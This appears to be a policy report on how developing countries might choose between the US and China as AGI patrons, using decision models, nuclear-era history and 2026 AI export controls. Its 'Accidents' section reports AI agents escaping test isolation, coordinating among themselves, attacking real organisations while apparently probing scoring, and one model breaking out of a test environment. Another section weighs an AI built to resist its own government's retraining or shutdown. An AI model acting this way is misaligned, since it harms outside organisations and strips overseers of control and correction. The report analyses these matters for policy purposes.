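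Two parts of his argument should encourage a country that fears a dominant AGI state. He thinks both sides have more reason to strike such a bargain when the gap in power is large. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly, because foreigners can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them. The second point favours the United States over China as a patron.

But Roland (2003), in a review of Ikenberry's book, notes that it concentrates on modern "non-predator" states. The book therefore shows how a fairly well-behaved winner might restrain itself, but not how likely a winner is to behave well. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the book as a first step but doubts that institutions bind powerful states in the way it claims.

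The order that Ikenberry finds durable connects rich industrial democracies, and poorer countries experienced it differently. In 1948 the United States signed the charter of the Organization of American States, which forbids members to intervene in one another's affairs. Six years later the CIA helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala, which had signed the same charter. The organization did not protect Guatemala once Washington thought its own security was at stake.

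AGI might also remove the dominant state's reason to compromise. In 1945 American leaders needed Europe and Japan to recover, and had reason to secure good terms while their country was at its strongest. A government that expected AGI to widen its lead every year could wait and dictate better terms later.

Recent American politics has further weakened the case that a dominant state would keep its promises. In *Dual Collapse*, Musgrave says scholars who expected outside incentives to keep the United States on its old course were wrong because they neglected what its political parties do. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) describes how the United States withdrew from UN bodies and dismantled its aid agency in 2025, though it treats a fragmented order as more likely than outright collapse.

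Ikenberry himself has become less confident. In Maben's interview *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (2026), he says the order is now more likely to collapse, and that other countries will doubt American commitments even after President Trump leaves because they know a president like him can return. He still thinks institutions are hard to destroy, and notes that leaving NATO would take an act of Congress. He wants Congress to take back control over tariffs and security from the president. A foreign government therefore has reason to prefer an American promise that Congress has written into law to one that a president can cancel with an order.

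### The Vassal's Wager in numbers

According to *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, middle powers can neither compete seriously in the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone, so they may resort to the Vassal's Wager, a bet that one superpower will win and later show them goodwill.

The wager succeeds only if the patron does four things. It must win the race, keep control of its AI, and avoid a war with the other superpower, which might attack if it saw that it was about to fall permanently behind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's theory to raise a similar worry, and finds a significant risk of war before either side has superintelligence. Finally, the patron must show restraint towards an ally that can no longer do anything to it.

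A minister can put this into a simple formula. Let C be the chance that people keep control of the AI, and P the chance that the superpowers stay at peace. Let q be the chance that the chosen patron leads. The country's treatment afterwards is worth somewhere between 0 and 1: s if it was the winner's ally, r if it was the ally of the winner's rival, and n if it stayed neutral. If war and loss of control are both worth 0, the choices have these values:

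- Siding: C × P × (q × s + (1 − q) × r)
- Neutrality: C × P × n

Suppose q is 0.6, s is 0.7, r is 0.2 and n is 0.45. Siding is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.50, before multiplying by C × P, and neutrality is worth 0.45. Siding is the better choice here, but small changes in these values reverse the result.

| What changes | Siding | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The winner treats its allies a little worse (s = 0.6) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
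| Either superpower is equally likely to lead (q = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Siding speeds up the race and lowers C × P by 15 per cent | 0.425 | 0.45 |

Siding with a superpower is the worse choice if it lowers C × P by more than a tenth. One small country could hardly have that much effect, but forty might if their support persuaded a superpower that it could win the race by hurrying. Malawi can therefore largely ignore its own influence on the race, but a country as large as India has to take it into account.

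The value of being the winner's ally, s, depends on whether the winner keeps its promises. Suppose it is 0.9 if the winner keeps them and 0.3 if it doesn't. An s of 0.7 then implies a two-in-three chance that the winner keeps them, and siding stops being the better choice when that chance falls below about 53 per cent. But a winner that cheats its allies might treat neutral countries just as badly, which would also lower n, the value of staying neutral. The decision should depend on how much better the winner would treat its allies than everyone else, and on what the country has to give up to become an ally.

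*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes kinds of bad treatment that are more ordinary than conquest. A country that depends on a superpower's AI could face stolen data, restricted services, foreign values built into its models and poor terms of trade, or its supplier could quietly withhold the best systems. Some of this could happen to an ally without anyone in the superpower thinking they had broken a promise. The *Blueprint* also warns that a country that avoids dependence by using less AI may fall further behind, so n could be lower than 0.45 for a government that stays neutral by forgoing the technology.

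The formula makes war equally bad for everyone, which probably overstates the value of siding with a superpower. A country that hosts its patron's data centres gives the other superpower a reason to attack it. Suppose war has a 20 per cent chance and is worth 0.1 to an ally and 0.3 to a neutral country. That raises the value of neutrality relative to siding by 0.04. With C at 0.85 and P at 0.8, siding was ahead by only 0.034, so this change alone would make neutrality the better choice.

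The formula also leaves out the possibility of waiting. A neutral country might be able to join the leader once the leader is 90 per cent likely to win. Waiting would be better than siding now if the leader's treatment of latecomers were worth more than about 0.53, compared with 0.7 for early allies. But the leader would need new allies less by then and might offer them very little, and it might not be clear who was ahead until it was too late to join. Still, waiting suits a country that can easily keep its support in reserve, such as one that can offer votes or minerals.

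With C at 0.85 and P at 0.8, siding, the better choice in the original example, is worth only 0.34 out of a possible 1. Raising C × P from 0.68 to 0.76 would increase the value of neutrality to 0.342, slightly more than that. A country would gain about as much from a modest improvement in safety and peace as from choosing the right patron. It can't produce that improvement alone, but it should be reluctant to join an alliance that forbids it to support inspections or limits.

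### What America did with the only atomic bombs

From 1945 until 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is the nearest historical test of how a democracy behaves with a decisive technology, and the United States treated both its rival and its allies more gently than a pessimist would have expected. It did not attack the Soviet Union, although some people in the West called for war before Moscow could build a bomb. It spent about $13 billion on European recovery under the Marshall Plan, and Britain received the largest share. In April 1949, four months before the first Soviet test, it signed the treaty that created NATO.

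Restraint was also sensible because American power was limited. For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had only a few dozen bombs, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from supporting a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or blockading West Berlin. It gave Washington far less power than a decisive strategic advantage would, so American restraint is encouraging, but we cannot infer from it how the United States would act without a serious rival.

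The United States behaved worse over the technology itself. In August 1943 President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec. British scientists joined the American bomb project, and each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it.

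Roosevelt died in April 1945. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator McMahon. It stopped officials from sharing most atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. The wartime agreements were still secret, so most members of Congress did not know they were breaking a promise. McMahon reportedly said later that there would have been no such Act if he had seen the agreements.

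Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. A year later it gave up its right to be consulted about American use of nuclear weapons, in return for a limited exchange of information. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States resumed close nuclear co-operation in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could manage without American help. By then, the Soviet launch of Sputnik had also frightened Washington into wanting capable allies.

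If the United States could do this to Britain, its closest ally and a contributor to the project, a developing country should not rely on a private understanding with a president. It should publish the terms and, where possible, get Congress to approve them. Legislators could still break the promise, but they would not do so by accident. Britain's way of recovering its position is much harder to copy, because no poor country could build its own AGI after losing access to an American one. The June 2026 cut-off of foreign AI users had a similar effect on friendly countries, though it did not last nearly as long.

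The United States cut Britain off from atomic research even as it was paying for Britain's recovery and promising to defend it. A dominant state may be generous with money and protection while refusing to share the technology that makes it dominant. This is fairly good news for a country that mainly wants medicines and development aid, but one that wants a working copy of an AGI would probably be refused, even by a friendly patron.

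### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better test for developing countries because most of them belong to it. States that renounced the bomb kept the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, and members promised to share the technology as fully as possible. The treaty also commits every member, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

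The Non-Proliferation Treaty bound states without nuclear weapons more firmly than states that had them. Inspectors could check whether Ghana was diverting uranium, but nobody could check whether the United States was negotiating in good faith, and the treaty set no date for disarmament. All five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty still have their weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow both wanted cuts.

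The nuclear powers kept other parts of the bargain better. None has used the bomb against a country without one since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poor countries treat cancer with radiation and breed better crops. But supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear exports, and in 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty and had tested bombs. That gave countries that had kept their promise not to build bombs reason to question what they had gained.

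The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for only 25 years, which gave states without nuclear weapons leverage when it came up for renewal. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers agreed, among other things, to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the text on time, but the US Senate rejected the ban in 1999 and it has never taken effect. By then, the other members could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire. A developing country that signs an AI agreement should keep a renewal date in it, and should make its own obligations lapse if the superpower misses a deadline.

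In 2014 the Marshall Islands, a country of some tens of thousands of people, tried to enforce the promise to disarm by bringing cases against nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. The United States had tested 67 nuclear devices in the islands between 1946 and 1958. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, so the court never decided whether the nuclear powers had kept their promise.

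When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

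Ukraine might not have been able to turn those warheads into a usable deterrent, and the other powers might not have let it try. But it made the kind of concession that worried the Finns in 1939, giving up something physical in return for a promise about the future. The United States and Britain sent a great deal of military aid after 2022, but the memorandum did not oblige them to, and other states would be unwise to count on the same response. A country that gives up mineral rights, an independent data centre or a Chinese supplier should get something equally physical in return, such as machines on its own soil.

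### Making a promise expensive to break

If a strong state keeps its promises only while it benefits from doing so, weaker states can try to make breaking them more damaging. Forethought suggests that America's allies should demand the power to disable American data centres. If the United States took their chips and then withdrew access to its AI, they could shut down the machines its lead depended on. Forethought also says that putting data centres in vulnerable locations could serve the same purpose. Mutual vulnerability kept nuclear rivals cautious, and here it would give a weaker state leverage after it had delivered its side of a deal.

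The power to punish a broken promise helps keep the peace, but the power to win by attacking first makes war more likely. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, no peaceful division is safe once attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Data centres that anyone could disable in a surprise attack might therefore increase the risk of war between the superpowers. Any shared switch would need to work slowly, require several governments to agree and leave time to correct a false alarm.

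Poor countries would have little use for such a switch even if they had one. If Malawi shut down a data centre after losing access, it might also cut off clinics in Zambia that were still paying customers. Few people would believe Malawi's threat to use the switch, and the United States could retaliate in many ways that Malawi could not survive. Allies such as Japan or Germany might hold switches, but would be unlikely to use them on Malawi's behalf. At best, their vulnerability pact would indirectly benefit other countries by keeping the United States from becoming all-powerful.

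Fearon notes that a rising state can reassure others by transferring some of its new strength to them. European powers once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. The AI equivalent would be for the leader to deliver computers, training and models to weaker states before it gets far ahead. But it would have to hand over enough to reassure them, and the McMahon Act suggests that it would be least willing to share its best systems.

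### An AI that refuses to subjugate other countries

The second stage of Forethought's plan for middle powers is an attempt to build the promise into the technology. If the United States were about to become dominant, other countries would first ask it to slow down. If it refused, they would ask it to design its superintelligence never to help attack them or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow much richer than everyone else.

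Forethought suggests that Washington might accept because most American leaders do not want to conquer Japan or Ghana, so they would give up little they value. In return, other countries would keep trading and have less reason to attack American data centres or threaten nuclear war. This resembles Ikenberry's bargain, except that the restraint would come from software instead of institutions.

To be binding, though, the restraint would have to survive any later attempt to remove it. A future president might order engineers to retrain the AI, switch it off, or build a stronger one without the restriction. Congress could change the law, and as a last resort the army could destroy the machines running the AI. The promise would be secure only if all these attempts would fail, but then Americans would have permanently handed political and military power to an AI. Forethought admits that Americans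 might find this insane.

Other countries would also struggle to check that the restraint was real. Inspectors might confirm how developers had trained a particular AI, but they would also need to know whether Americans using other AI systems could overpower it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. Nobody has a method for inspecting that, and a poor country would have to rely on somebody else's judgement.

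Binding the United States may also conflict with keeping people in control. An AI that resists its own government's bad orders may also resist its builders when they try to correct a mistake they made in building it. In the Vassal's Wager example, suppose a refusing AI raised the value of being the winner's ally from 0.7 to 0.9. Siding would then be worth 0.62 instead of 0.50, before multiplying by C × P. But the gain would disappear if the design lowered C, the chance of keeping control, by more than about a fifth. That is a serious possibility, since nobody knows how to build such an AI safely.

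The plan would also leave out much of what developing countries need. An AI that refused to invade Bangladesh could still help American companies replace Bangladeshi garment workers. Forethought also mentions training the AI to guarantee other countries equal access. That would help more, but equal commercial terms would still favour countries that can pay.

Weaker versions are more realistic. Forethought recommends asking now for transparency about the written rules that govern powerful AI systems in the US government, and for military AI that obeys international law. A later government could reverse both, but others might notice, and engineers or officials might object. Developing countries could ask China for the same things. Forethought wants countries to press constantly, because their leverage shrinks as the leader pulls ahead.

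## How the United States and China have treated other countries so far

Neither superpower has AGI yet, but both have had to decide how much access foreigners get to their best AI models. These decisions are better evidence than speeches because somebody loses something when they are made. In June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from two American models without warning, and in October Beijing proposed requiring licences to export the strongest Chinese models.

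### Eighteen days in June

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected companies and agencies, because Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that it would be dangerous if hackers could use it. These organisations used it to repair their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios reports that Anthropic also planned to admit 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It does not name the countries, so it is unclear whether any of them were developing countries.

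In the second week of June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It again limited Mythos 5 to a select group, but sold Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. For a few days, programmers in Nairobi and New York could use the same model.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by shutting both models down for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the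 first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary testing. That order explicitly barred compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but others soon did. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the government had received a warning that users could jailbreak Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A person close to the White House said the warning came from Amazon. Another source said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

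Anthropic disputed most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the jailbreak it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a way to defeat them broadly. Anthropic argued that no leading company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. A spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

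Outsiders cannot settle this argument, because neither side has published the evidence and each had reasons to exaggerate. But a foreign government can still judge the order itself. A jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Lagos, yet the order would have let the criminal in Ohio keep using the model. The order makes more sense as a defence against foreign spies, though it treated a Ghanaian nurse the same as a Chinese intelligence officer.

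The US government restored access for Americans first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

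In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic made all three commitments to the US government, and none guarantees foreign customers a warning before another cut-off.

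Among friendly countries, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is never a good idea to have only one option, and some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". But Leicht told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, which limited the damage. Customers whose software switched automatically to the newest model were most at risk. A health ministry could therefore protect itself a little by running its essential services on a model one generation old and using the newest one only for work that can wait. This would not help if the US government restricted a whole company or every American model.

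Congress has considered making such powers permanent. In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed a law that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that it had not moved forward by late October. A law would be better for foreigners than a letter sent on a Friday evening, since the government would have to defend its reasons before a judge. But the right to sue would belong to the company, so a ministry in Lusaka would depend on its supplier to bring the case.

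### A licence for Brazil

A new Commerce Department rule on chips took effect on 19 November. It is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in third countries, but it also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. The department thinks chips sent to these five countries are unusually likely to end up in China. It can add more countries later, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

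The rule doesn't ban sales to Brazil, but officials will consider each application separately, according to Exame's *EUA incluem Brasil em regra para chips de IA; entenda* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) says nobody knows how many shipments the rule will affect. The rule also covers Singapore, even though Singapore helped found Pax Silica, an American alliance.

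Under one exemption, a recipient with its headquarters in the United States needs no licence for chips it sends to these five countries, provided that the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can. The reason may be that Washington finds it easier to supervise its own firms. Even so, the rule makes it harder for Brazilians to own machines and easier to rent them.

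Some of the world's poorest countries face much tighter limits. Afghanistan, Haiti, Sudan, South Sudan, Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are among the countries under American arms embargoes, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says officials will normally refuse direct sales of advanced chips to them. A data centre anywhere also needs a licence to provide a large amount of computing power to a company from one of these countries. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

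That is roughly thirty times what it takes to run the full version of Kimi K3, so a Congolese company could still rent enough computers for most purposes. Although Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, the company would struggle to own those computers.

For most other developing countries, the rule removed a threat by formally cancelling a Biden-era regulation that was never enforced. That regulation would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips and controlled the export of some model weights.

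### Beijing's proposed licences

China's government began to reconsider sharing its AI openly while it was still promoting that openness. Between early June and early July 2026, its Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including some unreleased ones. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) attributes this to a Reuters report based on three people who knew about the talks. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

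Later that month, President Xi told the conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness, but he also called for "security and controllability". Many people took the call for openness as a promise. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a tension between the two statements that Beijing had not yet resolved. Openness prevailed for the time being, and Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online ten days after the speech, a day ahead of schedule.

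Chinese scholars had been developing a compromise they call "tiered governance". At a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers should register basic open-source technology, frontier technology should go through security reviews and export controls, and technology bearing on national security should normally stay closed. By late July, an account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

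On 16 October the government published draft rules along those lines. They cover 23 AI technologies, and a Chinese company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of three conditions, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads the draft:

- training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
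- it ranks in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety or some other measure.

No Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold by then. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Only four had 2 trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3, but several companies had models about half that size and will probably pass the limit soon. The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't specify which ones count. Officials could use it to restrict almost any good model they wanted to keep in China. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that covers a model with 2 trillion parameters only if its developer also trained it on data that China considers sensitive.

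The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control, and that the rules are not aimed at any country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes them as a timely, routine update of a list that China needs now that it exports technology as well as importing it. That is partly true, but in recent years Beijing has mostly used the list for technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare earth processing. Adding AI models suggests that it sees them as a source of influence too.

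Much of what poor countries already use would be unaffected, because the controls would not apply to models that are already public. Nobody would need permission to keep running Kimi K3, for example. The government also promises quick or automatic licences for open-source exports. But companies must now register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and covers unfinished deals. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

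The consultation ended on 15 November. In early December, lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Even so, Beijing is moving roughly two years earlier than Kotasthane and colleagues forecast.

Companies were changing their behaviour before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their models. The draft rules may explain Alibaba's decision, but so may commercial interests. Earlier in the year, the company had kept another strong Qwen model closed, which Webster thinks was for business reasons, and then released the weights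 of a later one.

The Chinese proposal is gentler than the American order in that no foreign hospital lost a model it was using, and companies had a month to comment. It is worse in that it exempts the kind of access that is easiest to cut off. A foreigner could keep using a controlled model through a Chinese company's app or website, but putting the same model on a foreign computer would count as an export. The export licence could be automatic if the Chinese company owned that computer. A Chinese-owned data centre in Zambia might therefore receive a future model automatically, while a Zambian-owned one would have to wait for Beijing's permission.

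Washington's chip rule favours American owners in Brazil in much the same way. Neither government seems to object to foreigners using its AI as long as one of its own companies owns the machines. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies have a reason to release their biggest models before the rules become final, so the next few months may be a good time to download them.

### Limits that covered Americans

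If developing countries can't easily avoid depending on foreign AI, it matters whether the suppliers' safeguards protect foreigners. The best-known dispute over such safeguards suggests they mostly protect Americans.

In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. During negotiations in early 2026, Anthropic asked for two exceptions. It did not want the military to use its models in fully autonomous weapons, because it said today's models were too unreliable and would endanger American soldiers and civilians. It also objected to "mass domestic surveillance of Americans", which it called a violation of fundamental rights. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to national security, as Harris and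 Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

In August, a judge in California ruled that one of the government's two designations was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. At the end of September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Meanwhile, Chatham House says, the president instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

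Anthropic took a risk for its principles, and Americans are safer as a result. The weapons exception would also have helped foreigners, since the United States would probably use autonomous weapons mostly abroad. But the surveillance exception, like the safeguards Amodei proposes for the United States, would have left the government free to analyse the messages of everyone in Honduras.

American surveillance law also protects foreigners less than Americans. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, but they may not use it to target Americans. In 2022 President Biden created a body to hear foreigners' complaints about American surveillance, but only from people in places the United States had approved. By the end of 2024 these were the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway,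 Britain and Switzerland. No African, Latin American or South Asian country had qualified. China offers foreigners no better protection, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The appeals court still found a security risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that standard, every foreign government that uses an American or Chinese model has the same problem, with far less power over the supplier than the Pentagon has. A ministry could quote the judgment when it asks for a fixed copy of a model and the right to refuse updates.

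### Coups, and the police in Kampala

Some people who worry about AI and political power expect the first AI-enabled coups to happen in developing countries. These countries use frontier AI but don't produce it, so the rules on its use come from abroad and may not cover what happens there. A model that refused to help plan a coup in Washington might still help plan one elsewhere. A foreign company or government could also have a motive to help, such as gaining minerals, market access or a friendly vote at the United Nations.

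There is a precedent in Guatemala, where the elected government was taking over unused land owned by the American company United Fruit. The company lobbied Washington against the government, and in 1954 the CIA helped overthrow it. A further part of the argument is that once somebody has used AI to take control of a poor country, others will have a tested method to try in richer ones, so Americans and Europeans have a selfish reason to care.

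The claim about weak protection is convincing, but the claim about timing is less so. When the presidential guard seized power in Niger in 2023, it needed guns and access to the president. AI would have added little, and a state that keeps its records on paper has fewer systems for an AI to take over. Suppliers might also apply some rules in every country. Anthropic's published principles for Claude forbid it to help anyone seize power illegitimately, inside or outside the United States, although specialised versions for governments may follow different rules. A downloaded model offers less protection, because the independence that keeps Beijing from interfering with a health ministry's use of it would also keep any outsider from restricting a junta's use.

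A sitting ruler who wants to stop opponents from organising seems a more likely early user of AGI than a group of plotters. Rulers have apparently used older technology this way. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians in Uganda had helped the police get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. The police then stopped rallies he was planning and arrested him and dozens of his supporters. The newspaper also reported that Huawei staff in Zambia had helped officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who had criticised the president, and that the police had tracked the bloggers down.

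Huawei rejected the allegations completely, saying that an internal investigation had found no such conduct by its employees and that it had neither the contracts nor the ability to do these things. The newspaper found no evidence that managers in China had known or approved, or that Huawei's equipment was especially suited to the purpose. But a spokesman for Zambia's ruling party told its reporters that the telecoms regulator worked with Huawei to find people who spread what he called fake news. Local officials probably asked technicians on the spot for help and got it.

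If so, keeping Chinese companies out would not solve the problem. Israeli and European firms have sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and opponents. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that the United States had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. Citizens of a country with weak courts would gain less from a change of supplier than from a law that makes police and army purchases of AI public and requires a judge's approval before anyone uses it on a named person.

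### Accidents that reached outsiders

American companies have also failed to contain their own AI agents. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place to download open models. An investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

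The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then checked its own tests and announced at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. The attack on Hugging Face is worrying for countries that rely on open models, because its website supplies them. A government that stores copies should check that they match the originals, in case somebody tampers with the site.

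In June an OpenAI agent had also opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. Australia is one of America's closest intelligence partners. If it had to wait that long, a poorer country with no such partnership might never hear about a similar intrusion, and few poorer countries have the experts to detect one. This is a good reason to put a deadline for reporting incidents, perhaps 72 hours, into every contract with an AI company. The deadline would bind only a country's own suppliers, though, and an escaped agent may well attack a country that has never bought anything from its developer.

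China has had fewer known AI accidents than the United States. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute but did not try to enter other companies' websites. Hackers have also used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. That was misuse rather than loss of control, but either can cause the same harm, such as locking a hospital out of its files.

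The known American accidents don't prove that Chinese developers are more careful. People know about those accidents largely because the companies admitted them and let outsiders investigate. A Chinese company might have fewer accidents or might simply report fewer. Webster gives another reason for doubt. Chinese experts have told him that if AI produces some extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably meet it first, since they are ahead. Officials in Beijing may therefore expect a warning before they have to act. That would leave everybody else relying on the Americans to survive the danger and be honest about it.

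### What people think of the two powers

Public opinion is a rough guide to which superpower a government could choose without provoking opposition at home. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, about 28,000 of them outside the United States, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union and 55 per cent for their own government.

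The surveyed countries included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil but no low-income country, and over half were rich. The results are therefore a better guide to opinion in Europe than in Malawi. The interviews also took place more than a year before Washington's June order, which may have lowered trust in the United States.

Africans have been warmer towards both powers. Afrobarometer, a research network, interviewed 48,084 people in 34 African countries between 2019 and 2021. On average, 63 per cent said that China had a positive influence on their country, and 60 per cent said the same of the United States. Asked which country offered the best model for development, 33 per cent chose the United States and 22 per cent chose China. These interviews are older still and did not cover AI, but they suggest that many Africans see no need to choose between the two, which would broadly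 suit a government that wants to keep ties with both.

Neither poll shows which superpower deserves trust. People can judge a road or a vaccine that a foreign government has paid for, but hardly anyone outside the industry can judge how that government supervises its AI companies. A high rating helps a minister who wants to sign an agreement, but it is weak evidence that the other side will keep it.

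### What so short a record can show

Washington cut foreigners off from a leading model once in the roughly eight months between the launch of Mythos and the beginning of December 2026. Suppose it does this either about once a year or about once a decade. The chance of exactly one cut-off in eight months is about 34 per cent at the yearly rate and about 6 per cent at the slower rate. A minister who initially thought these rates equally likely should now put about 85 per cent on the yearly one. That figure is probably too high, since people are studying these particular months because something happened in them. But a country signing a five-year contract should still plan for at least one interruption.

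It is harder to draw lessons about AGI from these months because neither government was dominant. Washington had to consider Chinese competition, and Beijing wanted foreign customers. These pressures may be a big reason for their milder decisions, such as the quick return of Fable 5 and the Chinese exemption for online services. A clear winner would have less reason to be mild.

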